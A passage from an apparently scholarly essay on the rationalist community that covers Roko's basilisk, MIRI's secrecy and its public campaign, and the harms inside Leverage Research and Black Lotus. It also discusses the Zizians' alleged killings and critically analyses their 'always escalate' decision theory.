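Most LessWrong users had never accepted Roko's argument. The forum's own account now includes the rebuttal that such a threat would require a great deal of shared information and trust between the person and the machine, neither of which appears to exist. During the ban, members could not post that rebuttal on the forum, where worried readers would look for it. Outsiders told the story instead, often as proof that the community believed in the basilisk. Yudkowsky has denied that he deleted the post because he thought the idea itself was truly dangerous, but the ban and the lack of open discussion made his denial hard to believe. The ban also failed to control information because members, unlike people in a closed household, could read about the basilisk elsewhere on the internet.

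Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017) presents the episode as a case of implicit religion, a term for secular commitments that work the way religious ones do. The argument resembles Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. It also treats the coming superintelligence as a being with intentions towards us. Singler finds this striking in a community that openly contrasts its own rationality with the religion of "Goddists". The resemblance is real, but most members rejected the argument, so the episode is better evidence of how the forum's founder handled a frightening idea than of what its users believed.

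### Jessica Taylor's account

Taylor had turned down a job at Google to work at MIRI for less money, and she thinks she did some of her best research there. She published her account in 2021, shortly after a former member of Leverage Research, another Bay Area group, had described bad experiences there. Taylor claimed that most of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019.

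Taylor describes a change of mood in 2017, when MIRI's leaders had come to expect human-level AI sooner and much of the research became secret. One prominent researcher was telling people at the time that it was five to fifteen years away. MIRI told researchers not even to ask one another about their projects, and to describe their work instead to an executive who could connect people working on similar things. When Taylor wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, people discouraged her, arguing that an honest public conversation about the date might make it arrive sooner. She noticed that such rules also made it hard to discuss the rules themselves.

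Several people told her that the world would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky, and she came to feel an enormous responsibility, believing that solving the problem was her job alone. Her social life was mostly inside the community, and much of it consisted of "debugging", in which one person helps another find and fix faults in their thinking. She writes that seniors debugged juniors but seldom the reverse. The practice resembles the mutual criticism at Oneida that Kanter described, except that power decided who did the criticizing.

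In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break, which also involved psychedelic drugs, and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She believed at the time that she had destroyed significant parts of the world. She asks whether that belief is surprising after more than a year among people who encouraged her to think a blog post might do that. One case can't show how much the setting contributed, but her belief matches what she says she heard at work, which is a reason to take the setting seriously. Readers asked how often such crises occur in startups or graduate schools, but nobody had figures good enough for a comparison.

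Taylor did not conclude that MIRI was a cult. She thinks ordinary companies also do a lot of psychological damage, and that she might have been no better off at Google or in a university.

Former colleagues disputed Taylor's comparison to Leverage more than her description of MIRI. One agreed that the leaders pressed their shorter forecasts on the staff, that MIRI kept some research secret, and that people there thought both the institute and Yudkowsky exceptionally important. But this colleague did not remember any rule against knowing in broad terms what others were doing, and had easily kept up with family and outside friends. The colleague thought that MIRI and CFAR had harmed people by accident, and that the mission suffered when those people burned out and left, whereas Leverage had deliberately used harm to keep people in. When Taylor wrote a second post, Soares replied that many of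 her claims seemed rooted in truth but "weirdly distorted".

Alexander, a psychiatrist, objected that Taylor had blamed the wrong group. He pointed instead to the circle around a former head of MIRI, who taught that nearly all institutions, including MIRI, were corrupt. He later added that he had spoken to this man, who disagreed with him, and that they were still working out what had happened. Taylor replied that crediting one person's conversation with so much power came close to Leverage's own beliefs about influence between minds. Alexander agreed that this was awkward.

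The exchange is most useful where the two sides agree. A critic and a defender who worked in the same office both describe secrecy, pressure to accept a forecast and a belief in the institute's unique role. They differ over how strict the rules were and whether anyone meant harm. To the community's credit, the argument took place on LessWrong, at length, with the critic taking part and the other side correcting itself in public. But it came about four years after the events, a delay Taylor attributes in large part to fear.

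### Research closed by default

In November 2018, MIRI made its secrecy a public policy. Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

One reason was that a theory of how to build controllable AI might also help people build powerful AI, and nobody could tell in advance which insights would do so. Researchers who worried about this had begun to shy away from their own ideas. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Soares also thought the early work would be of little use to anyone else. He compared it to the physicist Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, hundreds of pages of intuition that most scientists could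 safely skip because James Clerk Maxwell later compressed them into a few equations.

The comparison weakens the case for the policy, since Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday. Soares conceded much of this. He expected MIRI to have more trouble recruiting, raising money and collaborating with outsiders on the same problems, and to get less scientific feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere. He called these drawbacks substantial and expected MIRI to face most of them in full.

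MIRI's policy of secrecy left the judgment of whether its research was going well to the people doing it, who already shared its assumptions. A company that hides its methods still finds out whether its product works, but MIRI had no product. Soares wrote that outsiders would have to judge its progress mainly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations, and the policy then withheld many of those arguments. A LessWrong user in *On MIRI's new research directions* found the policy sensible because it would protect researchers' concentration. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, also welcomed it in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), as an experiment from which others could learn. OpenAI had already predicted in its charter that safety concerns would reduce its own publishing.

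They were optimistic, and Soares reported that none of them expected the new lines of research to end soon. MIRI (2025) says that technical research stopped being its main focus around 2022. Outside critics might not have saved the program, and might even have ended it earlier, but that would have freed several years of talented people's time. Taylor, who allowed that disillusionment might be coloring her view, doubted that the private work was as good as what MIRI had published before, and readers outside the institute cannot check whether it was.

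### A campus and a ritual

While MIRI became more closed to outsiders, the community around it acquired ordinary institutions. Lightcone Infrastructure hosts LessWrong and runs Lighthaven, a conference center in Berkeley. This is what Weber called routinization, and it allows the work to continue without the founder's constant input. Yudkowsky's distance from community building probably made the change easier, since he had few powers to hand over.

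The community also has a ritual, the Secular Solstice, which Raymond Arnold started in New York in 2011. People gather in midwinter for songs and speeches that move from light into darkness and back. Kanter would have classified this as communion. It demands little, and people can enjoy the singing without accepting any particular forecast about AI. A permanent meeting place may do more than the songs to keep the community together, if what Bader and colleagues found about communes and land applies to such a loose group.

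MIRI has also become more like an ordinary organization. Aaron Scher, one of its researchers, wrote a statement that MIRI recently published, and Bourgon, Soares and the founder, Yudkowsky, endorsed it on MIRI's behalf. Yudkowsky's essays are harder to replace, because they still supply much of the vocabulary that everyone else uses to argue.

### The turn to the public

In 2018 Soares insisted that MIRI's research was not a form of outreach, and Salamon, defending the institute, described it as "sitting reclusively off by itself". MIRI later reversed course and took up outreach. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) dates the new effort from early 2023, when Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* that was the magazine's most viewed web page for a week, and then gave a TED talk.

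The largest product of the campaign is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone will die, and that governments must therefore prevent it. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Its endorsers came from very different circles and included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon. In their first-anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled that a member of Congress had held up the book in the chamber in January 2026.

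MIRI is famous, but the rest of the safety field has not adopted its views. In *Book Review*, an essay on the book, Alexander contrasts MIRI with more moderate advocates, who want to keep AI companies honest, help the responsible ones stay in the race and study how the systems work. MIRI considers these measures far too weak for the danger. Alexander says it puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at around 95 to 99%.

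MIRI now tries to reach people who share none of its background. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduces a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots. MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will stay for the long-term risks. In the same months, its staff argued in a newspaper for a US-led global halt to frontier AI development and publicized a sample treaty. Its governance researchers also had six papers ready for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. Outsiders can criticize this work in a way they could not criticize the closed research. However, a large audience is a poor substitute for expert critics, because a book can sell well even if its argument is unsound.

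Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, and that he has stopped saving for retirement. This is good evidence that he sincerely believes the argument, but if Kanter was right about sacrifice, giving up those savings could also make it more painful for him to change his mind.

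Donors were less certain at first. In late 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It said it did not know how many of its past funders would support the new work. Past funders and others gave just over $1.8 million, enough to secure a matching grant of $1.6 million. By the following summer MIRI had reported further generous donations and bigger plans.

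## Leverage Research, Black Lotus and Benton House: three demanding groups compared

A few rationalists joined small groups that took up most of their waking hours. Leverage Research, an institute in Oakland, California, that mainly studied psychology, and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, left some members badly hurt. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, seems to have helped its residents. All three drew on the same young, idealistic population, so comparing them may show why their effects differed.

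AI mattered to these groups mainly as a source of urgency. Brennan points out that many rationalists who fear human extinction lack the skills to help prevent it. Someone who believes that depression or procrastination is keeping them from preventing extinction will try almost anything to fix it, including very long conversations about what is wrong with them.

### Ten interviews by an insider

The comparison comes from Brennan, who interviewed ten people associated with Leverage, Black Lotus, the violent Zizians and other nearby groups. Brennan also talked to people who remembered the community's early years. The interviewees included Brennan's former partners, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties produced candid answers from people who often distrust outsiders. The ties may also have made Brennan go easier on some interviewees, which readers can't check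 because most of them are anonymous.

The choice of groups is a bigger problem. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, and leaves some unnamed for privacy because they seem to have done no harm. A reader would most want to compare those unnamed groups with Leverage. The evidence on Benton House consists of a few fond memories, and people who had a bad time there may not have come forward.

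### Leverage's plan and its theory of the mind

Geoff Anders, who had developed his own theory of psychology while earning a doctorate in philosophy, founded Leverage in 2011. The fullest history is Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, published in July 2026. Anders showed her a chart of the life plan he had made as a teenager. Its first box reads "Answer all philosophical questions" and its last "Improve the world as much as possible". Psychology came early in the plan because Anders thought the world lacked insight into human behavior more than it lacked money or technology. He made this case to Jaan Tallinn, a software billionaire, and showed him a spreadsheet recording more than a hundred hours of work a week, which proved that he worked hard but was a weak test of his theory. Tallinn gave him $100,000, and the investor Peter Thiel later gave several times that.

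Recruits, many of whom came through effective altruism or LessWrong, could work on almost anything. Nearly all of them studied their own minds, and most ruled out AI early on because they concluded that nobody could pursue it safely.

Anders's Connection Theory holds that people have a few basic goals and that everything they do serves those goals, given what they believe. A person with a bad habit must therefore hold some belief that makes the habit seem useful, and changing the belief should end the habit. Researchers looked for the belief by "charting", drawing the person's beliefs and actions as boxes joined by arrows. Nevin Freeman, one of the first employees, charted his discomfort at walking past strangers and traced it to beliefs about whom society considers creepy. He talked these over with a colleague until they seemed to change, felt a wave of relief, and was noticeably less anxious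 in public afterwards.

In a second technique, "belief reporting", people formed a firm intention to tell the truth and then said what they really believed. The technique could not distinguish a deep belief from a passing mood. According to Brennan, someone briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship because of it.

Anders argued for doing without the usual checks. He asked Tyler Alterman, who had worked in psychology laboratories, whether he would need a controlled trial to believe that a pill made him float off the ground if he took two and floated for five minutes each time. Alterman and others concluded that they could look for effects so large that no trial was necessary. The argument works for levitation because people never float without the pill. But the results that impressed Leverage's staff were improvements in anxiety, in one researcher's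 cluster headaches and in scores at a fast computer game. Anxiety comes and goes, cluster headaches can stop for years, and people who keep playing a game get better at it. The researcher's headaches were still much milder eight years later, but hers is a single case.

### Work, housing and therapy in one building

Leverage occupied a four-story apartment building by a lake. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a 2021 post by an anonymous author with friends at Leverage, estimates that perhaps half the members lived there, while Brennan writes that all the researchers lived together. Leverage provided meals and transport and handled people's mail. Members mostly dated one another, and some foreigners' visas depended on their jobs. After leaving, some researchers found they could hardly manage ordinary life.

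Colleagues also debugged one another, as people around MIRI did. The anonymous post describes a Leverage "trainer" as both a manager and a therapist, who evaluated a member's work and also worked on the member's mind. A former employee replied that nobody had to accept training, that people could choose their trainer, and that trainers had no say over performance or pay, though two small teams may have been different. Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, however, wrote that her trainer told her that her funding was in question, partly because of concerns about her progress in debugging. Leverage had many teams with their own customs, so both may be accurately describing the parts of it they knew.

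Leverage's handbook warned recruits that the techniques seemed to cause shaking, severe depression, paranoia and nightmares, among other things. The warning was honest, but it also gave the staff a ready explanation when these things happened. James Dama, a chemical physicist who moved into the building in 2017, sometimes heard screaming and hysterical crying through the walls. Colleagues assured him that these were standard outcomes of the psychology program.

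The people running the sessions suffered too. Brennan describes a trainer who spent six hours breaking someone down and then could not sleep, because her own sessions had given her panic attacks. Everyone in such teams both harmed others and was harmed. Leverage was reluctant to fire people, and moved those who were doing badly or hurting others from team to team.

### Demons

Starting in 2015, a funder with esoteric interests introduced Leverage to teachers of energy healing and bodywork, a kind of therapeutic touch. The staff combined bodywork with charting to reach parts of the mind that charting alone seemed unable to. On July 4, 2018, Emily Crotteau, one of the main practitioners, called a meeting about safety. She had listed ill effects such as fever, nausea and bad headaches, and her colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis and rashes. She recommended slowing down.

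Crotteau told Laurenson that Anders then rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment. Anders says Crotteau and her friends were trying to monopolize bodywork. Leverage also had a financial reason to continue the bodywork. In 2017 Anders had promised Thiel that within three years Leverage would find or create ten "masters", people who excelled at some discipline, and bodywork impressed funders quickly.

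By then some researchers believed that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other unconscious signals. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Later many took the idea more literally, and some teams had to work around somebody's belief in magic even to decide whose turn it was to get groceries. One subgroup feared that its members could catch harmful "intention objects" from colleagues. They told Tee Barnett, a recent recruit, that he was passing these objects on whether or not he could sense them, and asked him to avoid a good friend. He refused and left the subgroup.

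A belief like this is hard to dislodge. If Barnett noticed nothing, that did not count against it, and believers thought that anyone who spent time with doubters risked infection. Members of the echo chambers Nguyen describes learn to distrust outsiders' motives, but people here learned that contact itself was dangerous, even with colleagues down the hall.

Freeman asked colleagues who claimed to read people from several feet away to say whether anyone was standing on the other side of a wall. They brought him examples they thought proved the ability, but he could always imagine an ordinary way they might have got the information. He still thinks they were pursuing something real.

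### The breakup and the exit agreement

Staff remember the last months of 2018 as the "Intention War", in which factions fought each other through occult rituals. On June 30, 2019, Anders told the assembled staff that the project no longer served its purpose, and cried as he took their photographs off the wall. He told Laurenson that he made the decision after seeing how miserable one of the psychology leaders looked. A few months later Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who had just joined the much smaller organization that kept Leverage's name, gave a calmer explanation, saying that the teams had become hard to coordinate and Leverage needed more central management, but many of the staff had joined because there was so little of it. That is probably also true, but a prospective donor would not have learned from it that people had been praying for protection from one another.

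Departing members were also asked to sign an agreement about what they would share with outsiders. Curzi wrote that Anders asked her to sign at least three times, each time saying that everyone else had. Two years later, in 2021, a board member of Leverage's sister company wrote that the agreement had never been legally binding, that only just over half of the people he was writing to had signed it, and that everyone was free to criticize. An unenforceable agreement can still keep people quiet, especially if they believe all their friends have signed it.

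Curzi spoke publicly that October in an essay of more than 8,000 words. Some effective altruists soon sent her $15,000 and set aside $85,000 for others who might write similar accounts. They said the money was meant to offset the risks of speaking up, not to compensate anyone for harm.

### Accounts that conflict

Curzi said she spent months in near-constant terror of mental invasion, and prayed for hours on most nights to get rid of demons she thought she had picked up from colleagues. Several former colleagues told Laurenson that they supported Curzi but disputed details, such as her use of the word "séances". The former employee who defended Leverage on LessWrong called its intellectual environment the best of their life. This person reported no pressure to do psychological work, and said the worst part of the job had been hostility from rationalists and effective altruists, including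 hate mail.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether anyone became psychotic. Curzi believed at least one person had. Laurenson contacted the person Curzi most likely meant, who denied it and said they had talked strangely because everyone in the psychology program did. That person's boss remembered them working normally. Oliver Habryka, a former intern at Leverage, said in response to the article that several people had clearly had what he would call a psychotic break.

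The denial is weaker evidence than it looks. In a discussion under *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, one reader recalled an acquaintance who said that God was speaking to him through his cereal box. A mutual friend took this as a metaphor. If, in ordinary life, a friend can miss that such a claim is meant literally, colleagues would find it much harder to notice where talk of demons was normal. Nobody has produced a diagnosis, so the question remains open.

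Laurenson is a close friend of Dama, gave a toast at his wedding to Crotteau, and has had experiences she compares to intention objects. She adds in *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'* that Anders was among those who encouraged her to write. Morris, in *Crying Through the Walls*, calls her account paid propaganda because she accepted $35,000 from a fund backed by Tallinn, who had also funded Leverage. The conflict of interest is real, but Laurenson employed professional fact-checkers, and her account dwells on screaming through the walls and a founder who overrode a safety warning, which propaganda would be unlikely to do. Her sympathies probably affected her interpretation more than her facts, especially where she leaves open the possibility that the staff had met something supernatural.

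Leverage published its own inquiry in 2022, which attributed many of the bad experiences to a complex, emotionally intense project and to "the challenges inherent to psychological self-improvement". Crotteau and Dama took part, hoping for accountability, and now consider the inquiry a whitewash. It counted only a handful of about 45 people as having had extremely negative experiences. Some people who had bad experiences refused to talk to the investigators, so the true number may well be higher.

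### Black Lotus and its leader

The harm at Black Lotus had a more obvious source. Brent Dill led the camp, which built a shared philosophy out of the role-playing game *Mage: The Ascension*. The philosophy was supposed to help members ignore social convention and take charge of their lives, but Dill gained a great deal of control over them because he supposedly understood it best. Interviewees told Brennan about sexual boundary violations and being coerced into taking drugs, and Brennan calls Dill an alleged rapist.

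Dill taught that people act from hidden selfish motives, and he dissected outsiders' choices to expose those motives. One interviewee thought this did more damage than the sex or the drugs, because it took so long to trust anyone again. He also persuaded some members that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If that were true, almost any sacrifice of their time, money or energy to cure him would be worth it. Many arguments about AI risk likewise hold that an enormous future benefit outweighs any present sacrifice, and here the person making the argument also gained from it.

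When a follower complained about his behavior, Dill asked several others for their opinion and sent the one who agreed with him to talk to the complainer. If each of four followers independently had only a 30% chance of taking his side, the chance that at least one would is about 76%, so he could usually find a sincere defender. The complainer heard an honest second opinion but never learned that others had told Dill he was wrong.

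One former member said the camp was wonderful whenever Dill was away. Another had been stuck in a dead-end job until Dill put him in charge of construction. He worked sixteen-hour days running a team of a dozen, and found he was good at it. If these memories are fair, removing Dill would have fixed most of what was wrong with Black Lotus.

Removing Anders would have done less for Leverage, because some teams had begun to hurt their own members without his direction. Brennan's interviewees were clear that no single person was to blame. They may understate Anders's responsibility, since he invented the original technique and rejected Crotteau's warning. He also had relationships with employees, and many staff believed these influenced who got resources.

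### What Benton House had in common with them

Benton House, which was meant to recruit talented young rationalists, was also demanding. One of them, Mike Blume, arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed. He told Brennan that he would drag himself out of bed because "the lightcone", rationalist slang for the future of the observable universe, depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health. Other memories of the house include learning to drive, writing a novel and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

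The table sets what people reported about each group against Kanter's six processes.

| Kanter's process | Leverage Research | Black Lotus | Benton House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Academic careers; for some, their health | Time, money and energy spent on the leader's depression | Effort that Blume says nobody could keep up forever |
| Investment | Housing, jobs and some visas | Responsible roles that members lacked elsewhere | Housing, and skills that residents could take with them |
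| Renunciation | Fading outside ties; in one subgroup, pressure to avoid a friend | Teaching that well-liked outsiders exploit people | None reported |
| Communion | Plays, sea shanties, dinners, group meditation | Building the camp together | Games, cooking and shared projects |
| Mortification | Charting, belief reporting, debugging | Teaching that everyone's motives are secretly selfish | None reported |
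| Transcendence | Faith in a plan to remake the world, and in the "masters" | Deference to the leader's insight | Belief that the future depended on residents' efforts |

Benton House had most of what bound people to Leverage Research and Black Lotus, including the sense of cosmic importance. It apparently lacked the practices that separate people from outsiders and expose their inner lives to the group. Three groups are too few to establish a rule, and "none reported" for Benton House means only that a few happy residents mentioned none.

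### Do outside goals keep a group healthy?

The pattern fits Brennan's main finding that groups do better when they work on something in the outside world and worse when they spend long hours analyzing their own members. When Brennan asked about daily life, one person in or close to a dysfunctional group recalled ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signaled an intention to let one's comrades down.

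The best evidence comes from inside Leverage, whose teams shared a founder, a building and a pool of recruits. The team that created Reserve, a cryptocurrency company, functioned fairly well, while even insiders thought the teams devoted to marathon debugging were more like cults. But people partly chose their teams, so steadier people may have chosen Reserve. Conflict may also have led to the debugging, since a team that is already quarreling has more reason to talk about itself.

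Black Lotus had the external goal of building a camp every year, but this didn't protect its members from Dill. Leverage's bodywork also had an external goal, satisfying funders, which made it harder to slow down. An outside goal probably helps only when a group's members can learn from it that they are failing, as programmers do when their code crashes. Funders may not provide that feedback, because they can enjoy a demonstration of a technique that doesn't work.

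Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs had caused the trouble, whereas many academics treat a group's beliefs as excuses for control. Blume's case suggests that a belief in huge stakes is not enough to ruin a group. Beliefs about what is hidden in other members' minds look more dangerous, because they make ordinary disagreement seem like a sign that something is wrong with the person who disagrees, and that person can no longer rely on their own private judgment to object.

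Vulnerability matters mostly because it affects whether a person can leave. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of such groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organization depending on whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. Brennan therefore advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and to be cautious about joining a demanding group if they have nowhere else to live. Brennan also suggests checking surprising claims with someone they did not meet through the group, and distrusting any long chain of reasoning that concludes it is acceptable to hurt people.

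One interviewee doubted that rationalists are more dysfunctional than other people and thought they were just more interesting about it. Brennan leaves the question open, and nobody has the figures to settle it. Laurenson offers some support, noting that many meditation retreats and self-improvement courses unconnected to rationalism require participants to sign waivers that list psychosis as a possible outcome. If intensive work on the mind carries this risk everywhere, Leverage's methods may explain more of what happened there than its members' rationalism does.

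### What secrecy cost the research

Leverage's practical projects lasted better than its psychology program. Leverage ran some of the first effective altruism conferences, and in June 2026 Reserve's token had a market value of more than $60 million. The psychology program left a manual on charting and a few reports, most released after the breakup. One outsider who read Anders's reports found nothing in them to support the staff's belief that they had made deep discoveries.

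In 2012 Leverage invited criticism by posting its evidence for Connection Theory. A reader replied that the evidence was weak and that the theory conflicted with much of what psychologists already knew. The group later published very little. Hesketh-Rowe explained that writing up results took time away from research, that the unusual methods were hard to explain, and that some findings seemed dangerous to share. Each reason is plausible, but the work became harder to explain the longer the group waited, because the staff's private vocabulary kept growing. Few of the staff had professional training in psychology, so they needed outside reviewers more than most researchers do.

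Teams also kept their work secret from one another, so the better-run teams couldn't correct the worse ones, and the worse ones began to suspect sabotage. Outsiders unintentionally added to the isolation. At rationalist parties, Leverage's staff had to justify or apologize for their employer, so they went less often. Brennan advises friends of people in such groups to stay in touch and talk about ordinary things.

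Many former members of the psychology program now work as private coaches, so clients are paying for methods that nobody has properly tested. In 2022 Anders and the outsider who had read his reports made a $100 bet as a modest test of the research. The outsider will give the money to a charity of Anders's choice if, by October 2032, a Leverage paper based mainly on its pre-2019 research has at least 100 citations from people who never worked there. Otherwise Anders will pay.

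## The Zizians and the attack on Sam Altman's house: two routes to violence

Leverage Research and Black Lotus mostly hurt their own members, but prosecutors accuse several people around Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer and blogger, of killing outsiders. The press calls them Zizians and links them to six deaths since 2022. According to *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (Ramer, 2026), LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. The homicide cases were all still pending at last report, so most of what follows about who killed whom is allegation.

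### From AI safety to a barricade

LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016, hoping to work on AI safety. In a newsletter essay on the group, Read recounts that LaSota attended workshops and became well known around MIRI and CFAR. A senior person at CFAR then told her she was probably "net negative" for the effort to do something about AI. By 2019 she had turned against both organizations and was repeating a former employee's accusation that people at MIRI had committed sexual crimes and used donations to hide them. Read does not endorse the specific accusations.

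In November 2019, LaSota and three associates put on masks and barricaded the entrance to a CFAR reunion. Police arrested all four, who later sued Sonoma County over their treatment by the police. In a pamphlet, the protesters attacked MIRI's claim to be making AI safe and asked, "What is alignment but morality?" Their grievance was typical of breakaway groups, but they had no funder or institute to help them set up a rival organization. Alarmed rationalists built a website warning people about LaSota.

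LaSota meanwhile developed a theory of good and evil on the blog. As Read explains it, quoting a sympathetic blogger, each half of the brain is a separate person, and goodness is a rare defect in one half or both. Under this theory, one person in 20 has one good half, one in 400 has two, and everyone else is neutral or evil and serves an evil system. LaSota also believed that any creature that might be sentient has the rights of a human, and therefore that eating meat was a holocaust. A reader who accepted all this would have little reason to listen to a neighbor, a judge or a parent.

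The group then withdrew. In 2021 LaSota skipped bail, and her lawyer later told the court that she had apparently died in a boating accident. Brennan found no former members to interview, and writes that members tend to cut themselves off from old friends. Brennan therefore calls any account of life inside the group speculative.

### Six deaths and the cases that followed

By 2022, several members of the group lived in Vallejo, California, on land that Curtis Lind had opened to people living in vehicles and containers. Lind was trying to evict them, reportedly over unpaid rent. In November 2022, days before the eviction was due, tenants allegedly attacked and badly wounded him. Lind shot and killed Emma Borhanian, one of the 2019 protesters, and wounded another, Alex Leatham. LaSota was also there, alive. Prosecutors charged Leatham and a third tenant, Suri Dao, with attempted murder. They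 also charged both with murder, on the theory that they were responsible for Borhanian's death even though Lind had shot her. Courthouse News (2025) reported that a dispute over consolidation was still delaying their trial in the spring of 2025.

Richard and Rita Zajko died of gunshot wounds at their home in Pennsylvania on New Year's Eve 2022. Their daughter Michelle, a friend of LaSota, turned 30 that day. Prosecutors charged her with the murders in June 2026. They say her mother had texted her an apology for their estrangement a few hours before the shootings, and that ballistic evidence links the scene to Michelle's home in Vermont. The district attorney called her guilt certain but conceded, "We don't have a smoking gun" (ABC News, *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents*, 2026). He believes she had accomplices but could not name them. Zajko denies killing her parents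 and has suggested in court filings that her father may have shot her mother and then himself.

Lind survived the 2022 attack and was due to testify against Leatham and Dao. On January 17, 2025, someone stabbed the 82-year-old to death outside his property. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old computer scientist who had studied at Oxford, with murdering Lind to stop him from testifying. According to Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025), the charge can carry a death sentence. Hopkins (2025) reported that Snyder pleaded not guilty that March.

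Three days after Lind's death, US Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car in northern Vermont. Police had been watching its two occupants since a hotel employee reported that they wore tactical clothing and that one was openly carrying a gun. Maland and one occupant, a German software developer known as Ophelia, died in the shooting that followed. The other, Teresa Youngblut, has pleaded not guilty to murder and could also face the death penalty. Keays reported in *‘Substantial concerns’* (2026) that Youngblut's lawyer has questioned whether the officers' accounts are accurate. A hearing in September 2026 was the first in more than a year. In *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, Keays (2026) described the judge as impatient with how slowly the government was sharing evidence. The judge set another hearing for November 23.

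Police in Maryland arrested LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank in February 2025, after a landowner complained about people parked on his property. All three face state trespassing, gun and drug charges. Zajko is also charged with providing the gun that killed Maland. LaSota, whom authorities call the group's leader, faces a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive, but none of the reported charges against her is for killing anyone. In mid-2026, a judge in the federal case ordered an evaluation of her mental competency. By November she was going to represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

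Two of the six people whom Read and others describe as murdered belonged to the group, and Lind shot one of those two while under attack. The other four were a landlord, a border agent and a member's parents. The group's interest in AI safety explains much less about whom members allegedly attacked than about how some of them met.

### The rule of always escalating

Brennan attributes the violence to an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose well) under which a person should always escalate when threatened. The reasoning is that someone who is certain to fight back, even when fighting would leave them worse off than giving in, may never have to fight because nobody will dare to threaten them. Under this theory, a person should judge a whole policy rather than a single act, so carrying out a ruinous threat can look rational if being willing to do so deters most threats.

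Suppose a person loses 10 points by giving in to a threat and 100 by fighting to the end. If people known to give in are threatened half the time, they lose 5 points on average. A policy of always fighting is better only if people who follow it are threatened less than one time in twenty. For the policy to deter threats, those who might make them must know about it, believe it and be free to back down. A landlord with an eviction date or an agent making a traffic stop probably meets none of these conditions. If threats still come half the time, people who always fight lose 50 points on average, ten times as much as those who give in, not counting the harm to everyone else.

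The rule also has no stopping point, because the other side's response to each escalation looks like a new threat. Many people accept a milder rule, never to pay a blackmailer, but they can follow it just by refusing to pay.

### Beliefs or isolation?

As with Leverage and Black Lotus, Brennan's interviewees blame the Zizians' beliefs, whereas many academics would blame isolation and control. Members argued for the decision theory seriously and coherently long before anyone was violent, and Brennan thinks they were acting on it when they became violent. The rationalist virtues of "taking ideas seriously" (acting on everything a belief implies) and "agency" (pursuing a goal even if that breaks the rules) may have made this easier.

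Snyder is Brennan's best evidence because he seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog, so she could hardly have controlled his sleep, housing or friends. But according to Read, he and Youngblut had applied for a marriage license in November 2024. If the charges are true, the belief may have reached him through someone he loved, which is how Lofland and Stark thought most conversions happen.

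Neither explanation seems sufficient alone. Most readers of LaSota's blog have presumably never attacked anyone. Leverage's staff were isolated too, but they prayed for protection from one another rather than turning to violence. Brennan acknowledges that isolation made the beliefs more plausible, and that the group's attempts to put half the brain to sleep at a time probably impaired its members' reasoning. My best guess is that members learned from the theory how to respond to a threat, and isolation cut them off from friends who might have told them that an eviction notice was not worth dying over.

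### When apocalyptic groups turn violent

Thousands of groups have expected the end of the world, and nearly all have waited for it peacefully. Sociologists who study the exceptions attribute much of the violence to the relationship between a group and its opponents. In *Apocalypse Observed* (2000), John Hall, Philip Schuyler and Sylvaine Trinh compared five violent groups, including Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana where more than 900 people died in 1978. They found that the danger was greatest when a closed group with an apocalyptic outlook faced organized opponents, often relatives and former members, who drew in the press and the state. The group could then read every inspection or hostile article as proof of its prophecy. Heaven's Gate, 39 of whose members killed themselves in 1997, fits this pattern poorly because it faced little opposition.

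David Bromley described the escalation in stages, from latent tension through open conflict to a final reckoning. At each stage either side can fight, compromise or withdraw, and most disputes end early. A dispute reaches the last stage when at least one side decides that its existence is at stake and the situation is intolerable.

In *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), Catherine Wessinger distinguished groups that outsiders attack, groups that turn violent because their own project is failing, and groups that believe violence will bring the new world. She put the Branch Davidians, whose standoff with federal agents near Waco, Texas, ended in a deadly fire in 1993, in the first category and Jonestown in the second.

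These scholars mostly studied groups that had already turned violent. Isolation, a sense of persecution and escalating conflict recur in their cases, but nobody knows how many peaceful groups had all three.

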